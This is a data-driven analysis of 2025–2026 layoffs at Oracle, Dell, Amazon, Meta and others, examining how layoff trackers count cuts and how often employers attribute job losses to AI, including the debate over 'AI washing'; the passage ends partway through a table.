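Oracle had about 162,000 full-time employees on 31 May 2025 (*Form 10-K*, 2025) and about 141,000 a year later (*Form 10-K*, 2026). It rounds each number to the nearest thousand, so the percentage for its small hardware business is very approximate.

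| | 31 May 2025 | 31 May 2026 | Change | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 50,000 | 43,000 | −7,000 | −14% |
| Services | 37,000 | 34,000 | −3,000 | −8% |
| Sales and marketing | 31,000 | 25,000 | −6,000 | −19% |
| Cloud and software operations | 29,000 | 26,000 | −3,000 | −10% |
| General and administrative | 12,000 | 11,000 | −1,000 | −8% |
| Hardware | 3,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 | −33% |
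| **All staff** | **162,000** | **141,000** | **−21,000** | **−13%** |
| In the US | 58,000 | 49,000 | −9,000 | −16% |
| Outside the US | 104,000 | 92,000 | −12,000 | −12% |

Every line of business shrank. Research and development lost the most people, although Oracle's spending on it rose from $9.9 billion to $10.3 billion. Among the bigger groups, sales and marketing lost the largest share of its staff. This fits the pattern in *Oracle Layoffs Hit Sales, Engineering, Security*, for which the trade magazine CRN read LinkedIn posts by departing employees.

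The split by country casts doubt on the widely repeated report that Oracle had laid off 12,000 people in India (Firstpost, 2026). Oracle's staff outside the US fell by only about 12,000 in total, and it was also cutting jobs in Romania, Canada and the Philippines. Both figures can be right only if Oracle hired thousands of people abroad during the year or if many of the laid-off employees in India left after May.

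### How the estimate of 30,000 spread

Oracle did not announce how many people it was laying off in the spring. Bloomberg (2026) reported in March that the company was planning thousands of cuts, some of them in roles it expected to need less because of AI. On 1 April, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2026) still described the number only as "thousands".

The higher number came from the investment bank TD Cowen, which estimated that Oracle might cut as many as 30,000 jobs. CRN presented this as an estimate and calculated that it would be about 19 per cent of the workforce. But Firstpost wrote that Oracle had reportedly cut around 30,000 jobs, and Helhoski and VanderKnyff stated as fact that it had laid off 30,000 workers on 6 April.

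Lee seems to have used the estimate too. On 1 April, his total for the year was about 40,480 layoffs at more than 70 companies. LatestLY (2026), an Indian news site, later reported his total as 71,447 at 80 companies. The count had risen by about 31,000 layoffs but fewer than ten companies, which is hard to explain without an Oracle entry of nearly 30,000.

Other compilers probably also started from round numbers. SkillSyncer listed 30,254 layoffs at Oracle, and HR Dive reported that TradingPlatforms had 25,254 on 26 June. The two figures differ by exactly 5,000, so each compiler may have added the same 254 documented layoffs to a different estimate.

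Oracle published its staff numbers in late June. By September Lee had lowered his entry for the company from 30,000 to close to 21,000. Without that change, the 2026 total would have been about 9,700 ahead of 2025 on 2 September instead of 699.

### Why 21,000 is not the number of layoffs

The annual report does not prove TD Cowen wrong, because the fall in staff also depends on hiring and attrition:

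layoffs = 21,000 + hires − voluntary departures

Oracle's workforce figures do not include hires or departures, but it was certainly hiring, because it filled only 20 per cent of its open positions above entry level with existing employees. If 12,000 people, about 7 per cent of the workforce, resigned or retired, then Oracle laid off 18,000 people if it hired 9,000, and 30,000 if it hired 21,000.

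Oracle recorded $1.8 billion of expenses under its 2026 restructuring plan, mostly for severance. That is about $86,000 a person for 21,000 layoffs or $60,000 for 30,000. Both are plausible for a company with two-thirds of its staff outside the US, so the cost doesn't settle which layoff count is right either.

The 141,000 employees Oracle reported at 31 May also include workers who already had notice of their layoffs, if Oracle counted people as employees until their last day on the payroll. LayoffTracker lists WARN notices for 1,193 Oracle workers in California and Washington whose jobs ended on 1 June, the day after the headcount. Another 96 jobs in New York ended on 1 July. Layoffcheck's *Oracle Layoffs* dates the notice for one of the California offices to 1 April, so these people learned of their layoffs in the spring.

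WARN notices cover only a small part of Oracle's US cuts. *Oracle Layoffs*, a separate compilation, lists 19 notices from May 2025 to April 2026, covering 2,629 workers. Oracle's US workforce fell by about 9,000 over nearly the same period. Some of the difference comes from resignations and from layoffs at offices where the cuts were too small to require a notice.

Oracle has continued to cut jobs since May. Gulf News' *Tech layoffs near 154,000 in 2026 amid AI restructuring* (2026) reported a round affecting about 600 people in Romania, which TradingPlatforms had added to its list by 2 July. The cuts of about 3,000 people in India followed in September, according to Free Press Journal. Hale's *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring* (2026) reported that Oracle laid off an undisclosed number of employees in mid-September while still hiring for AI and data-centre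 roles. This may have been the same round as the one in India.

The drop of 21,000 employees in Oracle's filing doesn't include any of these later layoffs. Oracle will report its next staff total in mid-2027, and by then new hires may have offset some of the cuts.

### What Oracle spent and the reasons it gave

Oracle's layoffs came in a year when its profits rose and its spending on data centres more than doubled. These are the main figures from the 2026 report, in billions of dollars:

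| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | 12.4 | 17.1 |
| Cash from operations | 20.8 | 32.0 |
| Capital expenditure | 21.2 | 55.7 |
| Free cash flow | −0.4 | −23.7 |
| Restructuring and other expenses | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Total borrowings at year end | 92.6 | 129.5 |

*Free cash flow* is the cash a company earns from its operations minus its capital expenditure. Oracle's was negative $23.7 billion because it spent more on data centres and other assets than its operations brought in. It made up the difference mainly by borrowing. It issued $43 billion of bonds during the year and raised another $5 billion by selling preferred stock.

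Oracle is building this capacity for customers who have already signed contracts. The value of its contracted but undelivered work rose from $138 billion to $638 billion. A Reuters story in Cyprus Mail (2026) named OpenAI and Meta among the customers and reported that Oracle expected net capital expenditure of about $70 billion in the current fiscal year. Notebookcheck's figure of $90 billion may be the amount before customers' contributions.

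Helhoski and VanderKnyff wrote that Oracle made the layoffs to fund its AI infrastructure, but the savings can pay for only a small part of it. At $200,000 a year per employee, having 21,000 fewer employees would save $4.2 billion a year, while capital expenditure rose by $34.4 billion. The $200,000 figure is probably too high, since most of the workforce is outside the US. Oracle paid for the data centres mostly with debt and with cash from its existing business, though the layoffs may have helped to reassure lenders and shareholders.

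Oracle's restructuring and other expenses came to $1.84 billion, up from $374 million. Severance, cancelled contracts and similar costs made up $1.78 billion of that, and other operating expenses made up $59 million, although press reports described the whole amount as severance and exit costs. Oracle had paid out about $1.2 billion under the 2026 plan by the end of May.

Bloomberg put the cost of Oracle's plan at up to $1.6 billion in early March, and Oracle raised the limit to $2.1 billion in a filing later that month. By 31 May, Oracle had not yet recorded about $300 million of that as an expense, which it could still use for the summer and autumn rounds.

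Oracle cites AI as a cause of job cuts in two places in its 2026 report. In the section on business risks, it first lists the usual reasons for changing its workforce: changes in management, products and strategy, performance issues, acquisitions, and "other internal and external considerations". It then adds that the use of AI across its operations has resulted, "and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". In the notes to the accounts, it describes the plan as a way to carry out strategic measures and become more efficient, "including through the adoption and integration of AI technologies across certain functions".

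The first statement is stronger than a typical risk warning because it describes cuts that have already happened. Oracle had reason to word it carefully, since a company can face legal claims over false statements in its annual report. But it did not say in which functions AI had replaced work or how many jobs were involved.

In the same report, Oracle attributes most of the plan's initiatives to its emphasis on developing and selling cloud products. It also reinvested some of the savings in other staff and locations. Reuters' description of the restructuring as "partly driven" by AI is therefore accurate, but the report does not support treating all 21,000 lost jobs as work that AI now does.

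### Dell's 11,000

Dell disclosed in a filing on 16 March 2026 that it had 97,000 employees, down from 108,000 a year earlier, according to CRN's *Dell Has Reduced Its Workforce By 27 Percent* (2026). Dell Technologies' *Form 10-K* (2026) covers the fiscal year that ended on 30 January 2026. Reuters' *Dell's workforce drops 10% in fiscal 2025* (2025) reported the earlier headcount, as of 31 January 2025.

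The 11,000 jobs therefore disappeared between 1 February 2025 and 30 January 2026. Of those 364 days, 334 were in 2025. If Dell shrank at an even pace, it lost about 10,100 of the jobs in 2025 and about 900 in 2026.

Two other trackers' pages suggest how the full 11,000 came to be counted in 2026. Layoffcheck's *Dell Layoffs* dates the figure to 16 March 2026, the day of the filing. Keenable's *Layoffs.fyi now counts 115,430 tech workers cut across 152 companies* (2026), a machine-made extract from Lee's site, also places it in March 2026, though the extract is not very reliable and its headline total seems to be several months old.

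Dell's workforce has been shrinking at about the same rate for three years. Business Today (2026) reports the staff numbers for 2023 and 2024, and Fox Business' *Dell workforce shrinks by 10% for third consecutive year* (2026) reports the severance charges.

| Fiscal year, ending around 31 January | Staff at year end | Change | Severance charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 133,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | 120,000 | −13,000 | $648 million |
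| 2025 | 108,000 | −12,000 | $693 million |
| 2026 | 97,000 | −11,000 | $569 million |

*The Layoffs List of 2026* (2026) notes that the 11,000 figure includes attrition as well as layoffs. ChannelNews' *Dell Cuts Workforce Again As AI Pivot Accelerates* reported that Dell had relied partly on attrition and reduced hiring rather than on large single rounds of layoffs. Neither source gives separate numbers for layoffs and attrition.

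Dell's severance charges show that it laid off a substantial number of people, but give only a rough idea of how many. At an average of $75,000 each, $569 million would cover about 7,600 people, or about 5,700 at $100,000. Charges per lost job fell from about $58,000 in fiscal 2025 to $52,000 in fiscal 2026. Attrition may have accounted for more of the job losses that year, or the payouts may have been smaller.

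Dell Technologies (2026) announced record revenue of $113.5 billion for the year, up 19 per cent, so falling sales do not explain the cuts. Demand for AI servers was strong. The company also raised the limit on its share buybacks by $10 billion.

In its filing, Dell attributed the savings to "employee reorganizations, limitation of external hiring, and other actions" that matched its investments to its priorities, according to Tech Newsday's *Dell cuts 11,000 jobs as workforce shrinks for third consecutive year* (2026). Layoffcheck cites an "AI-driven reorganization" as part of the reason for the cuts. But the passages that news outlets quoted from the filing are about costs and strategy and do not support the claim that AI took over the work of 11,000 people.

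### Amazon's two rounds

Amazon's annual report is little help in checking its layoffs. The company employs more than 1.5 million people, mostly in warehouses and delivery, so a cut of 16,000 office jobs is about 1 per cent of its staff, and a small change in warehouse hiring could hide it.

The figures come instead from Amazon's announcements of 14,000 cuts on 28 October 2025 and about 16,000 more on 28 January 2026. On the day of the first announcement, Fortune (2025) listed Amazon among several large employers with recent layoffs.

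Lee's count of 17,267 is 1,267 higher than the January round, so he must have added some smaller cuts. As of late June, TradingPlatforms counted 16,600 for Amazon. Neither total includes a later round close to January's in size.

Amazon's managers gave bureaucracy as the main reason for the cuts. Beth Galetti, who runs human resources, told staff in October that the company wanted fewer layers of management so it could move faster. She also described AI as the most transformative technology since the internet. Two days later the chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were about culture, and not really about money or even, for the time being, about AI. He said Amazon had grown quickly and ended up with too many layers. Galetti again cited layers and bureaucracy in January.

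Helhoski and VanderKnyff nevertheless include Amazon among the companies that explicitly blamed AI investment for their job cuts. That does not fit Jassy's explanation of the October round. But Jassy had told employees in June 2025 that he expected AI to reduce Amazon's office workforce over the next few years, so reporters understandably made the connection.

### Which year the cuts belong to

On 2 September, Lee's total for 2026 was only 699 higher than his total for 2025. Moving 350 layoffs from 2026 to 2025 would put 2025 ahead, by 122,956 to 122,955, because each move lowers one total and raises the other. If the 2025 total already includes the layoffs in question, removing the duplicates would lower only the 2026 total, so it would take 700 to put 2025 ahead.

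Oracle alone could account for that many. Seven months of its fiscal year fell in 2025. Eurofound, an EU agency that records large job cuts, lists an Oracle plan from 5 September 2025 to cut more than 3,000 positions worldwide, including 404 in Romania, with departures expected between 3 November 2025 and 3 January 2026. These employees would have left before the 31 May headcount, so they are part of the 21,000.

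US legal notices support this too. Of the 2,629 Oracle workers in the WARN compilation, 1,750 were in notices filed in 2026 and about 879 were in notices from 2025. Subtracting those 879 from the 2026 total would more than erase its lead over 2025, whether or not Lee had already counted them in 2025.

Dell has a much larger effect. The table shows the two totals with Dell's and Oracle's cuts counted in the year the jobs disappeared. The last row makes a similar change for Amazon, in the opposite direction.

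| | 2025 total | 2026 total | Year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs.fyi, 2 September | 122,606 | 123,305 | 2026 by 699 |
| 3,000 Oracle cuts moved to 2025 | 125,606 | 120,305 | 2025 by 5,301 |
| 10,100 Dell cuts moved to 2025 | 132,706 | 113,205 | 2025 by 19,501 |
| Both moved | 135,706 | 110,205 | 2025 by 25,501 |
| Both moved, and 14,000 Amazon cuts moved to 2026 | 121,706 | 124,205 | 2026 by 2,499 |

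Amazon's October message to staff gave most of those affected 90 days to look for another job inside the company. That period ended in late January 2026. If layoffs are counted in the year people leave, most of the October round belongs in 2026. The last row counts all 14,000 as leaving in January, which is too many because some will have left earlier or found another job at Amazon.

Counting every cut by the date the worker left would also change the totals in ways the table doesn't show. People who were laid off in late 2024 but left in early 2025 would count towards 2025. Oracle's layoffs since the end of May would raise the 2026 total, unless Lee has already listed them separately, and so would any jobs Dell has cut since the end of January 2026. At last year's pace, Dell would have lost about 6,500 more jobs by 2 September, but it won't publish the number until about March 2027.

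Dating cuts by when they were disclosed is simpler, but Dell's cuts then have to be dated that way in both years. Dell disclosed a fall of 12,000 in March 2025 and one of 11,000 in March 2026. Layoffcheck has no entry for the earlier fall. Lee probably has none either, since the largest entry in Keenable's extract, which starts in January 2025, is Dell's 11,000. This is weak evidence, because the extract is also missing Amazon's big rounds.

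If Lee left out Dell's earlier drop in headcount, adding it would raise his 2025 total to 134,606, about 11,300 above 2026. Leaving Dell out of both years instead would put 2025 ahead by about 10,300. If he included the earlier drop, he already counted Dell by disclosure date in both years, and 2026's lead of 699 stands.

The Challenger count has the same problem with Dell, because Challenger also took the number from the March 2026 filing. Its 2026 technology total at the end of August was 681 above the 2025 figure, so moving Dell's 10,100 cuts from 2026 to 2025 would have put 2025 well ahead. By the end of November, 2026 led by 24,005, and the same correction would reduce that lead to 3,805.

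## How often employers named AI as the reason

US-based employers cited AI for 142,393 announced job cuts from January through November 2026, or 21 per cent of the total, according to Challenger figures reported in Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). In early August, TradingPlatforms linked AI to 56 per cent of the tech layoffs it had counted worldwide. Challenger and TradingPlatforms cover different employers and use different standards for linking a layoff to AI. Both count stated reasons rather than verified causes.

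### Three meanings of "AI layoff"

An *AI-attributed layoff* is one that the company or the press linked to AI, whatever its actual cause. Lee, in *AI Layoffs Tracker*, a separate page on Layoffs.fyi, accepts three kinds of link:

- **Replacement:** An AI system does the work that the employees used to do. Salesforce reduced its customer support staff from 9,000 to 5,000, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that the company needed fewer people now that its Agentforce software was answering customers.
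- **Funding:** The company cuts jobs so that it can spend more on AI. The software maker Autodesk announced about 1,000 job losses in January 2026, mostly in sales, and said it was redirecting investment towards AI.
- **Disruption:** AI has changed the company's market. A tutoring website might lose students to free chatbots, for example, and lay off tutors because it has less work for them.

AI does the laid-off employees' work only in a replacement layoff. In a funding layoff, their colleagues may take it over or the company may drop it. In a disruption layoff, customers want less of it.

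The same layoff can have more than one of these meanings, depending on who describes it. The Irish Times (2026), in an article from the Financial Times, attributed Oracle's job cuts to increased investment in AI, the funding meaning. A former Oracle strategist in the same article, identified as Lindsay, described replacement. She said Oracle had pressured staff to use AI and that they were training something that would eventually replace them.

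Lee's definition also covers layoffs that only the press linked to AI. Amazon's October 2025 layoffs could therefore qualify, although Andy Jassy denied that AI was really behind them. *The AI Layoff Taxonomy*, a blog essay that sorts such layoffs into seven kinds, recommends recording who mentioned AI separately from what caused the cut. Lee's three meanings are simpler but don't make that distinction.

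### How Challenger decides that a cut is about AI

Challenger classifies job cuts by the reason in the employer's announcement. The 25 reasons in its July table add up to the 477,033 cuts announced by then, so it counts each cut under only one reason. When an employer names several, Challenger has to choose one or divide the cuts among them. TradingPlatforms uses a looser standard, counting any layoff in which AI was "a factor".

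In July, Visa announced a 7 per cent staff reduction as part of an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted the cuts as AI-related. Its AI category therefore includes cuts that employers make because of what they expect AI to do.

The other case was the 12 nursing jobs at Montefiore. The nurses' union said the hospital system was replacing people with AI software. Hospital leaders called this misleading but did not make clear what the product was. Challenger recorded the jobs as "Technological Update (possibly AI)", the category it uses when an employer gives new technology as the main reason and only alludes to AI.

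Cuts that employers openly attributed to AI more than doubled, from 54,836 in all of 2025 to 112,713 in the first seven months of 2026. Over the same periods, cuts in the "possibly AI" category fell from 20,219 to 12, all of them nursing jobs. The two categories together rose by about half, from 75,055 to 112,725. Part of the increase in openly attributed cuts is probably a change in wording, with employers naming AI where they would previously have hinted at it. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said companies had swung from hedging about AI to citing it aggressively.

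### The monthly swings

The figures below are Challenger's, except the AI numbers for January and February, which are estimates based on its published percentages and running totals. The September number is the difference between two running totals.

| Month of 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | about 7,600 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | about 4,700 | 10% |
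| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| **Total** | **692,510** | **142,393** | **21%** |

Blumenfeld reported that employers attributed 38,579 job cuts to AI in May, the highest monthly figure since Challenger began tracking AI as a reason in 2023. By August, AI had dropped to fourth among the reasons, and restructuring led with 16,173 cuts, according to Trading Economics (2026).

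The share depends heavily on which large employers announce cuts in a given month and how they explain them. Companies' actual use of AI is unlikely to have fallen by nine-tenths between May and October and then recovered within a month, as the share did. April and May account for 42 per cent of the year's AI-attributed cuts, and tech companies also announced the most cuts in those two months.

The choice of comparison month can make a rise look dramatic. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reported in its headline that AI layoffs had surged 16-fold in November. The calculation is right, but it compares November with October, which had the year's lowest count of AI layoffs. November's figure was less than twice July's.

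November also differed from the spring in that most of the AI-attributed cuts were outside tech. Tech companies announced only 6,949 cuts that month for all reasons, so at least 14,043 of the 20,992 AI-attributed cuts were in other industries. Procter & Gamble named AI as one reason for its plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 2030, and the insurer Allstate named it as a factor in its own cuts. Because Procter & Gamble's plan runs for years, the company can't yet know how much of the work AI will be able to do.

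### What the 21 per cent does and does not measure

The share of announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI more than quadrupled, from 4.7 per cent in the first eleven months of 2025 to 21 per cent in the same months of 2026. The number of these cuts grew by a factor of 2.6, from 54,694 to 142,393. The share grew faster because employers announced far fewer cuts for other reasons, especially in government. If the overall total had stayed at its 2025 level, the 142,393 cuts would have made up about 12 per cent of it.

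The 21 per cent covers every industry, not just tech. The 142,393 cuts attributed to AI include some at banks, insurers and consumer goods makers, so dividing them by the 178,450 cuts that tech companies announced, which gives 80 per cent, would overstate AI's share of tech layoffs. In May, for example, financial technology companies, which Challenger counts separately from tech, cited AI for most of their 5,731 cuts.

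The November figures put an upper limit of 128,350 on tech cuts attributed to AI, or 72 per cent of the sector's cuts for the year. This limit assumes that every AI-attributed cut before November was in tech and that every tech cut in November was attributed to AI. The true share is lower, but Challenger's published totals do not include it.

### Why the other counts give different shares

TradingPlatforms counted 91,215 AI-linked layoffs out of 163,427, IANS reported on 8 August. Challenger's AI count was higher at the end of July, at 112,713, but that was only 24 per cent of all the cuts it had counted. TradingPlatforms has a much higher share partly because it leaves out the government agencies, hospitals and shops that seldom cite AI. As of July, Challenger had attributed only one health care cut to AI since it began tracking the reason, and that cut affected 39 jobs at a Californian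 telehealth company.

TradingPlatforms also seems to require less evidence to link layoffs to AI. Its analyst Stanislava Savisheva said that the layoffs at Cisco, Monday.com and ServiceNow were all blamed on AI. Monday.com described its cuts as a restructuring around its AI product, and Cisco linked its restructuring costs to its AI strategy. For ServiceNow, the IANS article mentions only that the cuts coincided with its AI products passing $1 billion in annual contract value, which doesn't explain why the company needed fewer people.

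RationalFX attributed about one in five of the layoffs it counted to AI. Challenger's figure is similar, at 21 per cent, but the two are hardly comparable because RationalFX covers tech companies worldwide and Challenger covers all industries in the US.

SkillSyncer and TradingPlatforms both put AI's share at 56 per cent, but SkillSyncer counts layoff events and TradingPlatforms counts people. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose one company cites AI for 10,000 layoffs and nine others lay off 100 people each for other reasons. AI then accounts for 10 per cent of the events but 92 per cent of the people laid off.

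*List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025), which the education website Programs.com keeps up to date, gives a higher total. On 2 October 2026, it counted more than 170,000 employees affected by AI-related layoffs in 2026. The list draws on company disclosures, earnings calls and news reports that name AI or automation as a driver. Including automation widens the definition, since a warehouse can automate with conveyor belts and robots that involve little AI. The total is nearly as large as TrueUp's count of all tech layoffs three weeks later, so the list presumably includes many employers outside tech.

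### The case that companies exaggerate AI's role

*AI washing* means naming AI as the reason for cuts that a company made mainly for other reasons. Zillman (2026), in *'AI-washing' and 'forever layoffs'*, credits the term to the market research firm Forrester, which also applies it to companies that lay people off before AI has delivered the savings they expect. If Visa sincerely expected AI to reduce the work, its cuts might count as AI washing only under this wider definition.

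A layoff to fund AI is not AI washing if the company really does move the money to AI. Andy Challenger said of April's cuts that, whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was taking the money for them, according to CME Group. In CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*, the economist Daniel Zhao likewise said that many current layoffs were about moving resources, for example to a product that uses more AI. Such a layoff is little evidence of whether AI could do the jobs of the people who left.

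Evidence that AI replaced nobody at a company proves AI washing only if the company claimed AI had replaced workers. Many announcements are too vague to test. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) suggests checking whether the employer can name the work that AI will change. If it can't, the plan looks much like ordinary cost cutting. Salesforce passes this check because it named customer support and gave staff numbers for it.

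Critics of the AI explanation mostly question companies' motives for giving it. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Financial Times that he had seen no compelling evidence that these companies were automating much work. He thinks many of them announced cuts to impress investors. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, did not find the big announcements credible either. The management professor Peter Cappelli told CFO Brew that some of the talk about AI was spin, because investors like to hear it.

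The most direct evidence of motive is a December 2025 survey by the careers site Resume.org, which *The AI Layoff Taxonomy* cites. Of 1,000 US hiring managers, 59 per cent said they emphasised AI when explaining cuts because it was received better than financial trouble. Only 9 per cent said AI had replaced anyone. But hiring managers don't usually write a large company's layoff announcement, and a company can emphasise a reason that is also true. The survey supports the claim that employers see an advantage in citing AI, but it doesn't show how many of the announced cuts had other causes.

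### What Oxford Economics found in January

Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, concluded in January 2026 that the evidence of AI-driven job losses was "patchy". It argued that if companies were automating large numbers of jobs, productivity would have been growing faster, because they would be producing as much with fewer people.

The firm also noted that AI accounted for about 55,000 layoffs in 2025, or 4.5 per cent, compared with about 245,000 for market and economic conditions. The 4.5 per cent comes from Challenger's count of 54,836 AI-attributed cuts out of 1,206,374, so it can't be used to check that count, although *The AI Layoff Taxonomy* treats it as an outside check.

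The low share in 2025, 4.5 per cent, is also weak evidence of AI washing, because it measures how often employers cited AI and not whether they were honest about it. The share has since risen to 21 per cent, and two-thirds of the 214,218 AI-attributed cuts that Challenger has recorded since 2023 date from 2026. The January report's argument from productivity is stronger because it does not depend on how often companies name AI.

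### The question on New York's layoff form

Since March 2025, New York has required companies that file a WARN notice to state whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick the box for this must then specify on a second screen whether the technology was AI or something else, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose When Layoffs Are Due to AI*.

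In the first year that New York's layoff notices included a box for AI, no company ticked it. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reported in February that more than 160 companies had filed notices, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. The National Law Review gave two possible explanations, either that AI was not contributing to mass layoffs in New York or that it was and employers were not reporting it.

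None of the 160 companies ticked the box for AI, which is fewer than the national announcements would suggest. AI accounted for 4.5 per cent of announced cuts in 2025, and the same share of 160 companies would be about seven. The comparison is rough, because the 4.5 per cent counts job cuts rather than companies, and employers outside tech rarely cited AI at the time.

The form is also a poor test of AI washing because its wording fits replacement much better than funding or disruption. A company that cut its sales staff to pay for data centres could reasonably leave the box empty, even if it had told investors that the layoffs were about AI.

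The first year of answers also ended before companies began citing AI often. Employers announced 91 per cent of 2026's AI-attributed cuts in March or later. Answers from the second year would be more informative, especially from tech companies that cited AI publicly in April and May.

The clearest sign of AI washing would be a company telling the public that AI had replaced certain workers, then leaving the box empty for the same layoff. HR Grapevine does not show that the three large companies it names did this. All three had discussed adopting AI tools, which is different from blaming AI for a layoff. Amazon's empty box is consistent with Jassy's statement that its October cuts were about culture.

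### Whether investors reward AI layoffs

Savisheva argued that share prices rise after companies cite AI as the reason for layoffs, as would be expected if they cite it to please investors. She said investors now see mass layoffs as a sign of discipline, provided that the company presents them as a shift towards AI. According to the TradingPlatforms report, Cisco's shares gained 17 per cent in after-hours trading, Monday.com's gained 2.3 per cent, and ServiceNow's gained about 9 per cent in a week.

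Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and the report measured their gains over different periods. Share prices can also respond to other news at the same time, such as ServiceNow's sales milestone, which would have pleased investors even without layoffs.

The Financial Times looked at a larger set of job-cut announcements from the previous year and found that fewer than half lifted the company's share price the next day. Companies that cited AI trailed the Nasdaq, an index dominated by tech stocks, by almost 10 per cent over the 30 trading days after the announcement.

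These results count against the idea that citing AI works, but they don't rule out AI washing. Executives may wrongly expect a reward, or may be trying to limit the damage from bad news. Large gains at a few companies, such as Cisco and Block, could encourage others to give the same explanation.

The later fall relative to the Nasdaq also doesn't prove that investors punished companies for mentioning AI. Many of the companies were software makers whose shares had already dropped in a sell-off over fears that AI would hurt their business. They might have kept lagging behind the index even without announcing layoffs. Comparing them with similar software companies that had not cut jobs would be a better test.

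### Why some companies may play AI down

Other employers may have reasons to understate AI's part. Sarah Rodehorst, chief executive of the human resources software company Onwards HR, told Bloomberg that explicitly attributing a layoff to AI carried "real reputational risk" because of growing public scrutiny. She was speaking in June 2025, soon after New York changed its WARN notice form, and her remarks are excerpted in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025).

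Andy Challenger said in August that naming AI can win over investors but can also put off current staff and potential applicants. A company could therefore stress AI on an earnings call and avoid mentioning it on a state form or in a message to employees. That would explain the empty boxes in New York as well as AI washing does, and the available answers aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

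The Montefiore dispute shows why an employer might avoid naming AI. Under the nurses' new contract, the hospital system would have to meet union leaders if it was replacing workers with AI, so it had a reason to reject the union's description, accurate or not. The 20,219 "possibly AI" cuts in 2025 may include cuts by other employers that preferred to cite new technology in general.

The argument that employers understate AI's role in layoffs is based on their motives, as is much of the argument that they engage in AI washing. Neither Rodehorst nor Challenger estimates how many AI-related layoffs employers have concealed. Challenger expects the problem to get worse, because companies will word their announcements more carefully as governments begin to regulate AI-related layoffs. If that happens, his firm's AI count could fall even if AI is replacing more workers.

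## Meta, Microsoft, Block and Atlassian on AI and their job cuts

Meta, Microsoft, Block and Atlassian announced about 18,400 layoffs between February and July 2026. AI is part of all four explanations, but its role varies.

| Company | Announced | Jobs | Share of staff | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 26 February | more than 4,000 | about 40% | AI tools and smaller teams allow a new way of working |
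| Atlassian | 11 March | about 1,600 | about 10% | To fund investment in AI and enterprise sales |
| Meta | 23 April | about 8,000 | 10% | Efficiency, and to offset "other investments" |
| Microsoft | 6 July | about 4,800 | 2.1% | A wider reorganisation, as AI changes how people work |

If job cuts pay for AI, the savings should be a meaningful share of AI spending. If AI does the work of the people who left, the remaining staff should be able to produce as much as before. More figures are public for Meta than for the other three companies, partly because of leaks.

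### Meta's layoffs and transfers

Meta's chief people officer, Janelle Gale, told staff in April that the layoffs would take place on 20 May. She wrote in her memo that the layoffs would help the company run more efficiently and "offset the other investments we're making", according to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026).

Two days before the layoffs, Gale announced that 7,000 other employees would move to new groups working on AI products, including apps and *agents* (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) quotes her as promising a "flatter" structure with "smaller teams". One of the four groups was Applied AI Engineering, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta shifts 7,000 employees into four new AI units* (2026).

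Some of the transferred engineers went to data labelling, the less glamorous work of preparing examples for AI models to learn from. Klaric (2026) reports in *The Pulse* that infrastructure and product teams lost about 10 per cent of their engineers to layoffs and a further 20 to 30 per cent to data labelling. The engineers who moved to labelling left their teams to help build AI, not because AI had taken over their jobs.

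Meta's headcount fell by more than its May layoffs explain. Meta (2026) reported 78,865 employees at the end of 2025. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) reported 75,472 for 30 June, including about 8,000 people it had laid off in May. Without them, the company had roughly 67,500 employees, 14 per cent fewer than in December. About 3,400 of the lost jobs must have been lost through attrition or other rounds of layoffs. Reported job cuts at Meta for the year had reached about 10,400 by September.

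In June, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, admitted to "mistakes" in the overhaul (Sinkewicz, *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'*, 2026). He also told employees that he did not expect further company-wide layoffs in 2026 (IANS, *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026*, 2026).

### Whether AI could do the work at Meta

Meta had considered much larger cuts. The Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) describes Project OT (Organisation Transformation), which Zuckerberg and his senior managers devised in January. Under the plan, AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller teams would supervise them. Executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60 per cent, through layoffs and transfers in May and again in November.

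Meta confirmed that the project existed and described it as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff into priority areas such as producing training data (Stan, 2026, *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*).

The best evidence on output is an internal post by Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, reported by TechSpot. He wrote that changes to the code of Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220 per cent in a year, but the number of new or upgraded features that reached users had risen only 36 per cent. Meta was therefore making about 2.4 times as many of these code changes for each feature it shipped as a year earlier.

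A 36 per cent increase is still substantial, since Meta's workforce had stayed roughly the same size over the year to May. The question is how large a cut it could support. If a team shrinks and has to produce as much as before, each remaining person has to do more:

| Reduction in the team | Output needed from each remaining person |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times as much |
| 26% | 1.36 times as much |
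| 40% | 1.67 times as much |
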